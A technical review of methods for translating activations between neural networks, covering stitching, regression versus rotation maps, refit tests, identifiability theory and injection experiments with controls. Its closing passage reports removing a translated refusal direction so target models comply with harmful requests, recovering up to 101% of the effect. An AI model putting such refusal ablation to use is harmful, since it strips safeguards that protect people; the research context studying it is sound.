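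Another experiment joined a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. At the later layers, the joined network learned the shifted labels about as well as the original network had learned the real ones. Because the source and target activations were identical, direct matching would have left them unchanged, but task-loss matching found a map that turned each digit into the next.

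Smith and colleagues also joined an ImageNet network to one that recognizes ten bird species from their songs. The joined network sorted photographs from ten classes with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 77.98% for the birdsong network on its own task. It beat that baseline only when the map was placed immediately before the final classifier, where task-loss matching amounts to training a new classifier, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. With the map at earlier layers, accuracy ranged from 15.4% to 75.6%.

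Smith and colleagues think the maps worked largely because the source activations were well clustered. When they added more noise to the random clusters, accuracy fell. Poor clustering may also explain why activations from a network trained on images with altered textures reached only 49.17% accuracy in the ImageNet network. That source network was not very accurate on its own task either.

Researchers disagree about what it proves when task-loss matching fails. Balogh and Jelasity consider the method suitable for showing that two representations are not similar, since it can match almost any two representations and still failed on these. Smith and colleagues reply that training may simply not have found a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise treat the accuracy of a joined network as a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible. A failure is therefore stronger evidence of dissimilarity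 if it recurs across several starting points and training settings.

### Why accuracy still matters

The main argument for stitching is that, unlike similarity scores, it tests whether the target can use the source's information. Csiszárik and colleagues illustrated this by joining a network to itself and training the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

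A related weakness of direct matching is that it favors directions in which the activations vary a lot, whether or not the later layers use them. Suppose the target's activations have a variance of 100 in a direction that the later layers ignore, and a variance of 1 in the direction that decides the answer. A map that predicts the first direction perfectly and the second not at all has an R² of 100/101, or 0.99, but the joined network performs at chance. If the map instead predicts only the second direction, its R² is 0.01, yet the joined network gives the same answer as the target on every question. Csiszárik and colleagues found a milder version of this in real networks. When they limited maps to a few directions, those fitted by task loss gave much better accuracy than those chosen to explain the most variance.

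A reasonable compromise is to fit the map by direct matching and then measure the accuracy of the joined network. Balogh and Jelasity tested this combination by simplifying a layer's activations step by step and recording how much accuracy a linear classifier lost. The combined score's rank correlation with this accuracy loss was 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets and two network designs, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. The combination is a good general choice, although another similarity score did better on some of the vision transformers.

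### Direct matching can also rely on shortcuts

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that avoiding labels does not completely remove the problem. They trained a source network on CIFAR-10 images that each contained a colored pixel revealing the class, so the network could ignore the rest of the image. The target network was trained on ordinary images. Matching with labels and matching without them both still gave high similarity scores at the deeper layers. In a second experiment, both methods also relied on class-revealing pixels that neither network had seen during its own training.

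Direct matching can use such a shortcut because anything that predicts the class also predicts the part of the target's activation that depends on the class. In the fitting data, the pixel and the object always occur together, so the regression cannot separate them. The same could happen with a map between language models. If every medical question in the fitting data is long, the map may predict the target's response to medicine from the source's response to length. It would then do well on new questions from that dataset but fail on short medical questions.

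Athanasiadis and colleagues propose fitting the map on inputs that produce nearly the same activation in the source. They adjust random noise until the source's activation nearly matches its activation for a real photograph. They then fit the map to the target's response to this artificial image and test it on ordinary photographs. If the target relies on the same information as the source, it should respond to the artificial image much as it does to the photograph. With this method, the similarity between the giveaway-pixel source and the ordinary target quickly fell to chance as they moved to deeper layers.

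The remedy works with direct matching or with the target's outputs as labels, but not with ordinary labels, because a fit to ordinary labels never uses the target's response to the artificial image. It would also be harder to apply to language models, because text can't be adjusted in tiny steps the way an image can. Like the other stitching studies in this section, this one tested only image networks, so nobody has yet measured how often the same failures occur in language models.

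### How flexible should the map be?

The more flexible a map is, the more easily it can fit chance patterns in its data. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 weights (about 4.2 million) between pairs of small language models, using only 128 texts per map and no regularization. Such a map can usually fit its data perfectly even if the two models' representations are paired at random, so only its score on new texts is informative.

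A penalty helps, but its strength has to suit the scale of the activations. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues tried both ridge regression and the lasso, a penalty that sets many weights to zero. R² on TruthfulQA was 0.343 with ridge regression and 0.014 with the lasso. They concluded that the information shared between models must be spread over many coordinates.

The penalty may have been too strong. In the software they used, the first source coordinate to get a nonzero weight in the lasso must have a covariance with the target coordinate that exceeds the penalty, which was 0.0001. They had scaled every activation to length 1. With 4,096 source coordinates and 2,048 target coordinates, two coordinates of average variance have a covariance of at most 1/√(4,096 × 2,048), or 0.00035, even if they are perfectly correlated. If an average shared by all questions made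 up 80% of the squared length in each model, the maximum would be 0.00007, which is below the penalty. Most weights would then be zero regardless of how the models store information. Trying several penalties would show whether this one was too strong.

A nonlinear map, such as an autoencoder, adds further flexibility. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Armstrong and colleagues contrast their linear maps with ExpertSteer, a steering method that aligns models through an autoencoder.

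Smith and colleagues showed that a map between two models can produce convincing reconstructions even when the models' inputs don't correspond. They connected the encoder of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to the decoder of one trained on handwritten digits. In one version, they fitted the map by pairing each clothing code with a digit code, choosing the pairs to make the overall match as close as possible. The joined autoencoder turned pictures of clothing into recognizable digits, although there is no correct digit for a shirt. Direct matching is only meaningful if each pair of activations comes from the same input.

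### Rotations against regression

At the other extreme, researchers can restrict the map to a rotation, possibly with a reflection. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it cannot enlarge a useful direction or shrink an unreliable one. This makes the map harder to overfit but lowers R² whenever the correspondence is imperfect.

Suppose a rotation has already lined up the two models, so that one source coordinate x corresponds to one target coordinate y. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. An unscaled rotation predicts that y equals x. Its mean squared error is

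1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2 − 2ρ,

so R² = 2ρ − 1. Regression predicts ρx instead. Its mean squared error is 1 − ρ², so R² = ρ². Regression scores higher by (1 − ρ)², because it makes smaller predictions when the relation is weak.

| Correlation ρ | Unscaled rotation, 2ρ − 1 | Regression, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

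The formula for the rotation also holds for whole activations if ρ is the correlation over all items and coordinates, and the total variances and averages are equal. A full regression is less constrained than a rotation with one scaling factor, so with enough data it scores at least ρ².

This helps explain why rotation did so badly in *Thinking in Different Spaces*. Its average R² was −0.557 on TruthfulQA and −1.290 on GSM8K, compared with 0.343 and 0.256 for ridge regression. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a rotation cannot align the models' representations, partly because it scored worse than ridge maps fitted to shuffled pairs (−0.274 and −0.218). But a ridge map fitted to shuffled pairs can shrink its predictions toward the average, which a rotation can't do. The fair baseline is a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs, which would score about −1 under the conditions in the table.

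The TruthfulQA score of −0.557 is better than that and would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22. The GSM8K score of −1.290 is too low for the formula unless ρ is negative, which would be strange for a rotation chosen to make the two models agree. The predictions must therefore have varied more than the target's activations, missed their average, or both. Armstrong and colleagues say the rotation lacks the ridge map's scaling and constant, which fits this explanation. Subtracting both models' averages and adding a single scaling factor would show how much of the failure comes from the rotation itself.

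Gabriel and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. At the final layer of their five models, rotations into the shared space gave a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 on one set of texts and 0.93 on the other, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for linear maps. However, they subtracted each model's average before fitting the rotations and scored the results by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so neither of the faults that can push a rotation's R² below −1 would have affected their scores.

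The linear maps were also at a disadvantage because they had millions of weights and no regularization, while a rotation of 100 coordinates has only 4,950 free parameters. Gabriel and colleagues' method also reduced the activations to 100 numbers and aligned all five models together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. A ridge map on the same 100 numbers would be a fairer comparison.

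Between 25% and 75% of the way up the networks, the linear maps scored 0.56–0.67 and the rotations 0.26–0.40. *Thinking in Different Spaces* took its activations at 75%, so the linear map did better in both studies at a comparable depth. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a rotation is enough only where the models have converged, which in their study was the final layer. The shape of the activations may also contribute to the gap. In the middle layers of their four transformers, two directions contained at least 98% of the variance. A rotation keeps the source's proportions, so only the linear map can rescale those directions to fit the target.

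A rotation does not solve the coverage problem either. Ridge regression maps a direction missing from the fitting data to zero, but a rotation may map it to an arbitrary direction without shrinking it.

### Four checks

A good check is to fit the map without labels, by directly matching paired activations from the same inputs, and then report both R² and the accuracy of the joined network. A map already fitted by task loss can be refitted this way on the same inputs for comparison.

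**Compare the two losses.** Start task-loss matching from the direct solution and record how accuracy and R² change.

| Direct matching | Task-loss matching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | High accuracy | The target can use a close copy of its own activations, though both maps may rely on a shortcut |
| Low accuracy | High accuracy | Direct matching missed a small but important direction, or the task-loss map solved the task itself |
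| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | The models may not correspond at this layer, or the fit may have failed |

For the second row, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a further control: replacing the source with a randomly initialized network to measure how much unwanted learning takes place. If the joined network is nearly as accurate with an untrained source, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the trained source has learned. Shifting the labels, as Smith and colleagues did, tests for the same weakness from the target's side.

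Testing the joined network on a second task can show whether the map fitted the first task instead of the other model. The test compares two maps trained on the same inputs from task A, one by task loss and the other by direct matching. Both maps then run without further training on task B, which the target model must be able to do on its own. Because the maps have seen the same data, if only the task-loss map fails, the objective is the likely cause. If both fail, the problem may be poor coverage or a real difference between the models. Task B should need different distinctions from task A, because sorting another dataset into the same ten classes could reward the same shortcut.

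One check is to measure how far translated activations lie from the target model's own, or native, activations. One way is to train a classifier to tell the two apart and test it on new items. A simpler method is to compare each translated activation's distance to its nearest native activations with the usual distance between native ones.

Even a good regression map will not look perfectly native, because its predictions vary less than the real activations. In the one-coordinate example, their variance is ρ² times the target's, so a map with an R² of 0.34 produces about a third of the normal variance. A classifier could tell the translated activations from real ones by that difference alone, so the task-loss map's score should be compared with the direct map's rather than with a perfect score. Translated activations can also look native but be wrong for their input, as the clothing pictures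 that became digits show, so this check has to be combined with one that compares each translated activation with the target's activation for the same input.

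## Checking whether the two models agree on the new task at all

An alignment can fail on a new task because its fitting data did not cover that task, or because the two models encode the task in ways that no linear map can connect. Broader fitting data will not help in the second case. Both causes produce the same low score, so a researcher needs a test to tell them apart. The simplest is to fit a new map on the new task.

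### The refit test

1. Run both models on unlabeled prompts from the new task, using the original map's layers and token position, and keep some prompts for testing.
2. Fit new maps on growing subsets of the other prompts, for example 100, 200, 400 and 800, choosing the penalty λ again each time.
3. Score each map on the test prompts and check whether the scores level off.
4. Fit one map on both tasks together, with as many prompts from each as the separate maps had, and compare it with them.

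| New map on the new task | One map on both tasks | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scores well | Does about as well as the separate maps | The old fitting data did not cover the new task |
| Scores well | Does clearly worse than the separate maps | The two tasks need conflicting maps |
| Levels off at a low score | Also scores low on the new task | The models do not correspond linearly on the new task at these layers |

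The fourth step matters because a map refitted on the new task can fit well even when no single map fits both tasks. If the target's activation is 3 times the source's on one task and −3 times the source's on the other, a separate map for each task fits perfectly, but the best single map for equal amounts of data from both has an R² of 0.

The third step guards against blaming the models for a shortage of data. Suppose a researcher reduces the source's activations to p directions and fits an ordinary least squares map, which with unlimited data would reach a score of R∞. For normally distributed data, the expected score with n prompts is about

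1 − (1 − R∞)(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

With p = 100 and R∞ = 0.6, this gives a score of −1.5 for 120 prompts, 0.20 for 200, 0.47 for 400 and 0.56 for 1,000. Two models that correspond fairly well can therefore get a negative score even within one task. A ridge penalty reduces this effect, but if the score is still rising at the largest sample, we can't yet tell whether the models agree on the new task.

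If the score does level off at a low value, several comparisons help to explain it:

- **Other source models.** If every source predicts this target badly on the new task, the target's activations may simply be hard to predict. If only one source does badly, that pair is more likely to disagree.
- **The reverse map.** If the source encodes one quantity and the target encodes the same quantity plus an unrelated one of equal variance, the forward map reaches only 0.5 while the reverse map reaches 1. The source then lacks something that the target has.
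- **A nonlinear map.** If a kernel map succeeds where the linear one fails, the models share the information but encode it in different forms.
- **Other layers.** The models may correspond at a different depth.

A low score for the whole activation also doesn't rule out agreement on a single useful direction.

Maps fitted on either TruthfulQA or GSM8K had positive scores on new questions from the same dataset, so the two models correspond at least partly on both tasks. Complete disagreement therefore does not seem to explain why maps failed to transfer between the datasets.

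### Networks trained for different tasks

Real disagreement is easiest to study in networks whose training a researcher controls completely. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small six-layer transformers from scratch on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities. The networks saw each city only as a random ID number and never saw its coordinates. There were seven training tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or the compass direction from one to another. ("Task" here means what the network learned to do. The inputs for the comparison, the cities, stayed the same.)

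Networks trained on a single task reached high accuracy on six of the seven tasks, but could not learn to decide whether two line segments cross. Park compared the networks' activations for the cities using CKA. With the crossing task excluded, the similarity between networks trained on different single tasks fell as low as 0.48 at layer 5. The networks trained on distance were the least similar to the others. Even networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights sometimes differed considerably.

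Training on two tasks made the networks much more alike. Every comparison between the two-task networks in Park's main set had a CKA above 0.84. The average was about 0.85 in the later layers even when the two networks had no training task in common. Training on three tasks raised it only slightly. Park sees this as partial support for one of Huh and colleagues' explanations for convergence, which is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

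More varied data could also have contributed. Every network trained on 42 million rows in total, but each task supplied one million distinct rows, so the two-task networks saw twice as many different examples. All the networks had the same architecture.

A CKA of 0.48 does not rule out a good linear map. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from all six kinds of successful single-task network, so a map between two such networks could preserve the coordinates even if it predicted the rest of the activation badly. Park did not fit maps between networks, but this setup would suit the refit test well because it has about 4,500 usable cities and only 256 numbers per city.

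Large language models learn from very varied text, so they resemble the multi-task networks more than the single-task ones. Disagreement seems most likely on subjects that one of the models learned only through narrow training. Another of Park's experiments suggests how such disagreement might arise. He fine-tuned (further trained) a network already trained on all seven tasks, using questions involving 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. He then tried to locate the new cities with a linear probe trained only on the original ones. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning included distance questions as when it did not. When the invented cities were part of the original training, the probe located them as accurately as any others.

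The fine-tuned network had apparently stored the new cities in directions it did not use for the old ones. A map fitted on the old cities could miss those directions. Refitting the map on the new cities would show whether another model represents them in a corresponding way.

### Does similarity on one dataset predict similarity on another?

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. On each dataset, they computed CKA for every pair of models. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that the model pairs most alike on one dataset are also the most alike on the other.

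The correlation averaged 0.756 across pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so similarity between models on one dataset typically accounts for a little over half of the variation in their similarity on another. Medical images and a dataset of aircraft photographs had the lowest correlations with the rest.

Consistency depended mainly on the training objective. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for comparisons between models trained to classify images and models trained to match images with text. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that classification and image-text training tie a model's representation to the categories it learned, which are less useful on datasets that lack them. Another explanation they offer is that the layers they used in the self-supervised models may be further from the final output. Architecture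 and model size mattered less. The effect of training data is hard to separate from that of the objective, because some training datasets were used for only one kind of model.

The main limitation of a correlation for judging a map is that it ignores the overall level of similarity. If three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on another, the correlation is 1, even though every pair is much less similar on the second dataset. Similarity on a familiar task can help to choose which pair of models to try first, but it can't show whether that pair agrees well enough on the new task. Refitting the map on the new task can show this.

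### When matching outputs force a linear relation

Identifiability theory studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, two models with the same outputs must have linearly related representations.

The proof is short. A language model computes the probability of the next token y from its last activation f(x) and an output vector g(y) for each token:

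p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)).

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Then for any two tokens a and b, the log of the ratio of their probabilities must match:

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x).

If the activations have M numbers, take M such pairs of tokens. Put the differences between output vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

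f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀ.

The matrix A depends only on the output vectors, so the same A holds for every input on which the two models agree, whatever the task. If the models agreed on all inputs, A would translate between their representations at this layer on any task, and a map fitted at this layer could fail only because of the data or method used to fit it.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

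- Both models use the same set of tokens and have final activations of the same length, M.
- They give exactly the same probabilities on the inputs in question.
- The output vectors are varied enough to supply M linearly independent differences, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. This is called the diversity condition. Language models usually have far more tokens than that.
- The result covers only the last activation before the output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, describe the same question for earlier layers, where most of the maps in the previous sections operate, as an open problem.

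If the models agree on only one task, the equation holds only for that task's inputs. Let D(x) be the M differences between the two models' log-ratios on some other input. The same algebra then gives

f(x) = Af′(x) + (L⁻¹)ᵀD(x).

The result of a refit depends on D(x). If D(x) is zero on the new task, the old relation still holds. If D(x) is a linear function of f′(x), the refit succeeds but finds a different matrix, so the two tasks conflict. If D(x) cannot be predicted linearly from f′(x), the refit fails to the extent that D(x) matters.

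Estimating A from activations brings back the coverage problem, because the data determine A only on the directions that their inputs span. Agreement on only a few outputs also leaves A underdetermined. If two models match only in the relative probabilities of four answer options, this gives three independent equations, far too few to relate activations with thousands of numbers.

Most pairs of models also have activations of different lengths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions of diversity and equal length, and proves that two models with identical outputs are then linearly related only within the part of each representation that affects the outputs. Outside that part, the representations can differ arbitrarily. The result still requires a shared vocabulary, which models from different companies often lack.

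### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, and the usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues showed that even a tiny divergence does not guarantee similar representations. They built two models whose activations form clusters, arranged in a different order in each model, with the output vectors rearranged to match. As they made the output vectors longer, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The activations did not change, and the average canonical correlation between the two models' activations, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001.

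This is possible because the two models give the right token nearly all the probability. They disagree about extremely unlikely tokens, which hardly affects the divergence but greatly changes the log-ratios in the proof. A milder version appeared in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one training run, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. These networks had just two numbers per activation, which leaves little room for neighboring clusters, so the effect may be weaker in larger networks.

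*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) later proved that closeness does guarantee similarity when measured on the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A small KL divergence also implies close logits if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ, but this guarantee is very weak, because it only limits the squared distance between the logits to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

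If two models share a vocabulary, a researcher could compare their logits on both tasks before fitting any alignment. If the logits are close on the first task and far apart on the second, the models may well disagree at the last layer, and refitting the alignment there can test this directly.

### Information that the models share but hardly use

Even a successful refit shows only that the two models encode corresponding information. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested whether such information affects the models' answers. The main group contained 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test used 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

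Usama and Chang trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model's activations to predict the second model's success. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. To test whether the models used this information, they removed the directions that best predicted correctness from a model's activations, which changed only 1.5% of its answers. Only five problems had been solved by all 14 models, so they repeated the test on the 224 that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of the answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it.

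The evidence for this is fairly weak. The probe beat simple guessing by only about three percentage points, so there was little shared information to begin with. The paper's main text also doesn't explain how a probe built for one model's coordinates was applied to another's. A fitted map might have transferred more information. It is also unsurprising that the answers rarely changed, because a probe can predict success by recognizing easy questions, and a model doesn't need to know that a question is easy in order to answer it. The models may also have kept the same information in other directions, or in a nonlinear form that the procedure could not remove.

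In the same study, networks with random weights had a higher average CKA across all the problems than the trained models, at 0.864 compared with 0.612. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the shared architecture and inputs, which is another reason to be careful with a high score. The untrained-source control for model stitching also works for the refit test, where it shows how much of the new map's score comes from the architecture and inputs.

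## Testing translated activations inside the target model

A map can lose the one direction that the target's later layers use despite a high R², or preserve it despite a low one. To check whether the map preserves that direction, researchers have to put translated activations into the target and measure how its output changes.

### Three ways to intervene

A hook, a small piece of code, can change the target model's activation at a chosen layer and token while the model processes a prompt. The later layers then run as usual. Let h be the target's own activation at that point and ŷ the translated activation.

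- Replacement puts ŷ in place of h.
- Blending uses (1 − α)h + αŷ. With α = 0.25, three quarters of the target's own activation stays in place. With α above 1, the result goes past ŷ and away from h.
- Adding a carried direction uses h + av, where v has length 1 and a sets the strength. Researchers can also remove a direction, by subtracting the part of h that lies along v.

Adding a translated direction is the easiest of these tests for a map to pass. The map has to translate only one vector accurately, and because that vector is usually an average over many prompts, random errors in the map mostly cancel. Replacing activations requires a good translation of each one, so a map that translates directions well may still fail that test.

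If both models receive the same prompt, a perfect map fitted by direct matching would return exactly h, so replacement would leave the target's output unchanged. Replacement can therefore improve the target's answers only through differences between ŷ and h, which the fit counts as errors. This makes replacement on a shared prompt a good test of whether the target keeps working, but a poor test of whether the source can pass useful information to it. Testing that requires giving the source information that the target doesn't receive.

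### What each control rules out

Almost any large change to a model's activations changes its output, so an effect means little without controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The target's own activations, recorded and put back by the same route | The hook itself damages the target |
| Random vectors of the same length | Any vector of that size has this effect |
| Translated activations from a different item, or a map fitted to shuffled pairs | The effect comes from something that all translated activations share |
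| A random source direction sent through the map | The map turns any direction into one that affects the target |
| The target's own direction | The target can't be steered this way, even by a direction of its own |

A random direction sent through the map is a stricter control than one drawn directly in the target's activation space, because the map's outputs tend to lie along directions in which the target's activations vary. In a large space, the activations hardly vary along most random directions, and the later layers may ignore those directions.

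Shuffled pairs can also serve as a control for probes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a rotation to transfer a probe between models. The probe reached the highest possible score when the rotation was fitted to correct pairs, but the score fell to 0.33 on Falcon-Mamba when the pairs were shuffled, so the result depended on pairing the activations correctly.

Matching random vectors to the real one by length may not be enough, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of steering within single models, scaled each random direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did, to within 10%. If the real direction still affects the behavior of interest more, general disturbance can't explain the difference.

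Reinserting the target model's own activations on the same prompt should change nothing, so doing this checks the code. A more informative test inserts activations recorded on a different prompt. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) does this within one model, taking activations from a prompt that produces some behavior and inserting them into a run on another prompt. If the target's own activations don't carry the information across, a translated copy can't be expected to, and the problem is how or where the activations are inserted rather than the map between the models.

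### Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M

Zhang and Xin ran the most thoroughly controlled test of replacement. They translated activations from Pythia-160M into Pythia-410M, about two thirds of the way up each model, using 396 questions that require combining several facts from a passage. The two models split text into the same tokens, so Zhang and Xin could match the activations token by token. On activations scaled to length 1, the map had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 and an R² of 0.88.

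The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right word or phrase appeared anywhere in the output.

| What the target received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no injection) | 8.8% |
| Text written by the source, in place of the passage | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% translated activations | 4.9% |
| Translated activations as replacements | 0.3% |
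| The same, corrected to the target's usual length | 0.8% |
| Its own activations, put back | 8.8% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |
| Translated activations from other questions | 0.5% |

The target answered about 35 questions correctly without injection, but only one when translated activations replaced its own, and three when their length was also corrected. Putting the target's own activations back through the same hook changed nothing, so the hook did not cause the drop. Errors in length explain little of it, since correcting them helped so little. Even at the right length, a translated activation with a cosine of 0.97 to the real one differs from it by roughly 23% of that length, and errors that large were enough to disrupt the later layers here.

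Adding the translated activations at a strength of 0.01 did not detectably change accuracy. The difference from no injection was 0.4 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to 1.3). This is hardly evidence about the map, because if the added vector is no longer than the target's own activation, that strength changes the activation by at most 1% of its length.

The setup also made it hard for the translated activations to improve the answers. Both models read the full passage and question, so a perfect map would have left accuracy at 8.8%. The source was the smaller model and may have had nothing useful to add. Even plain text from the source didn't help. The target was so weak at this task that passing it information by any method was unlikely to show a benefit, and Zhang and Xin acknowledge that a stronger target might give a different result.

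The low baseline also makes the controls less informative. Translated activations from the right question did about as badly as those from other questions, but when nearly every answer is wrong, this comparison can't show whether the translation preserved any information about the question.

Replacing the first token's activation may have caused the collapse. In pilot runs for a separate study, Cárdenas Piepereit found that replacing this activation ruined all the text the target generated afterwards, because the activation is unusually large and the attention layers depend on it. If Zhang and Xin's replacement included the first token, leaving its activation unchanged might preserve much of the accuracy. Their result covers one pair of models, one kind of task and one depth. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) tried to build the same target model, Pythia-410M, from the weights of the 1.4B version.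 A ridge map between the two models' activations reached an R² of 0.84, but projecting the weights from one size to the other destroyed the model's function.

### Giving the target a question it has not seen

Cárdenas Piepereit's own experiment avoids the ceiling because the target's prompt was only the word "Answer:", without the question. He replaced the activation at the prompt's last token, halfway through the model's layers, with the translated activation for one of ten questions. The target then generated 25 tokens. To score the result, he ran this text back through the target and checked whether the resulting activation was closest to that of the right question, out of 20. As a control, he injected the translated activation for a different question.

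For Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, the right question ranked first in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none for the control. For the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target, it ranked first in 0% and 3.3% of trials. The retrieval score did not predict which injection would work, since the maps for all three pairs had picked the right activation from 20 candidates about equally often, 45% to 50% of the time.

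The positive result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs, and the test treated all 30 trials as independent even though they came from ten questions with three random seeds each. The seven successes could therefore have come from as few as three questions. The outputs were also only loosely related to the injected question and did not answer it. A question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about animals' legs.

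The failures in Mistral are hard to interpret without a control run that injects Mistral's own activations for the same questions. The maps seem to have been fitted to activations that summarize a whole question, but the injection replaced the activation of a single token. Some of the failure may come from this mismatch rather than from a poor correspondence between the models.

### Correcting wrong answers on TruthfulQA and GSM8K

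Armstrong and colleagues, whose study also found the collapse between TruthfulQA and GSM8K, report the most encouraging results for whole activations. For each of 20 model pairs, they collected the questions that the source answered correctly and the target did not. They blended the translated activation into the target at the last token, rescaled to the target's usual length, and counted how many wrong answers became right.

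The best correction rates ranged from 14.0% to 50.0% across pairs on TruthfulQA, averaging 25.2%. On GSM8K they ranged from 8.5% to 43.3%, averaging 25.5%.

Each of these figures is the highest of 128 results, from 16 combinations of layers and eight values of α, and choosing the highest inflates it. If the true rate were 10% in every setting and a pair had 60 eligible questions, the best of 128 independent settings would reach about 20% by chance. The real settings share their questions, so the inflation is probably smaller. Selection can't explain most of the effect for one target, Phi-3-mini, which corrected an average of 26.5% of its TruthfulQA errors across all sources and layers at α = 0.25.

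More importantly, the paper doesn't describe injecting random vectors as a control. The test includes only questions that the target got wrong, so any disturbance that changes the target's answers will correct some of them, and the test can't show how many correct answers the same disturbance would have made wrong. Armstrong and colleagues had already fitted maps to shuffled pairs as a baseline for R². Injecting those maps' predictions at the same strengths would show how many corrections come from disturbance alone.

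Armstrong and colleagues call their rates conservative because the scoring counts a right answer in different words as wrong. But the scoring could also count some wrong answers as corrections, because it looked for a reference answer, or for GSM8K the right number, anywhere in the output. When Zhang and Xin checked 65 outputs that contained the right answer as a string but did not match it exactly, only five were real answers. The rest contained it by accident or as part of something else. This error is less likely with full-sentence answers than with short ones, and probably most likely with single numbers.

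On GSM8K, a blending weight of α = 0.25 was best in 99.4% of configurations, and the average correction rate was 0.0% at α = 0.8 or above. Full replacement therefore failed on arithmetic even with a map fitted on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, most targets also did better with partial blending than with full replacement.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical representations are more fragile than verbal ones, but the design of the hook could also explain their result. The hook inserted a vector computed from the prompt and stayed active while the target model generated its answer. If it acted at every token, each new token received the same vector, which would harm a multi-step calculation more than a short factual reply.

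### Why R² did not predict the correction rate

The correlation between R² and the correction rate was about −0.07. Armstrong and colleagues take this to mean that the direction of a translated activation matters more than the variance a map explains. They may be right, but they did not test this separately, and a correlation near zero could easily have other causes.

On questions the target answered wrongly, a perfect map would reproduce h, the activation that led to the wrong answer. Once the prediction ŷ is close enough to h, predicting h more accurately should therefore lead to fewer corrected answers. Any correction must come from the difference between ŷ and h, which may include a trace of the source's correct answer, but R² counts that difference as error.

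The pairs' best R² scores also fell in a narrow range, between 0.62 and 0.68. With only 20 pairs, a correlation of −0.07 would have a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.38, so the true correlation could be moderate in either direction.

The targets also ranked differently on the two tasks. Phi-3-mini was the easiest to correct on TruthfulQA and the hardest on GSM8K, where its best rate was 23.7%. Llama-3.2-1B's best rate was higher on GSM8K (40.5%) than on TruthfulQA (16.7%). Each task had its own map, so the results support Armstrong and colleagues' claim that the method generalizes across reasoning domains only for the procedure, since no single map had to work on both tasks.

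### Carried directions and their controls

In the group's later study of carried directions, Armstrong and colleagues ran the controls that the injection experiment lacked. Random source directions sent through the map recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, no more than random directions drawn in the target model. The map therefore doesn't turn every direction into one that causes refusal.

The researchers also removed the refusal direction to see whether target models would comply with harmful requests. When they fitted the map on general questions, removing the translated direction had 71% of the effect of removing the target's own direction. Including harmful and harmless instructions in the fitting data raised this to 82%. The remaining shortfall arose because they had translated one direction at one depth and removed it from every layer. When they fitted a separate map at each layer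 and removed that layer's own translated direction, the figure rose to 101%. A map that works at one layer may therefore not supply the right direction for another.

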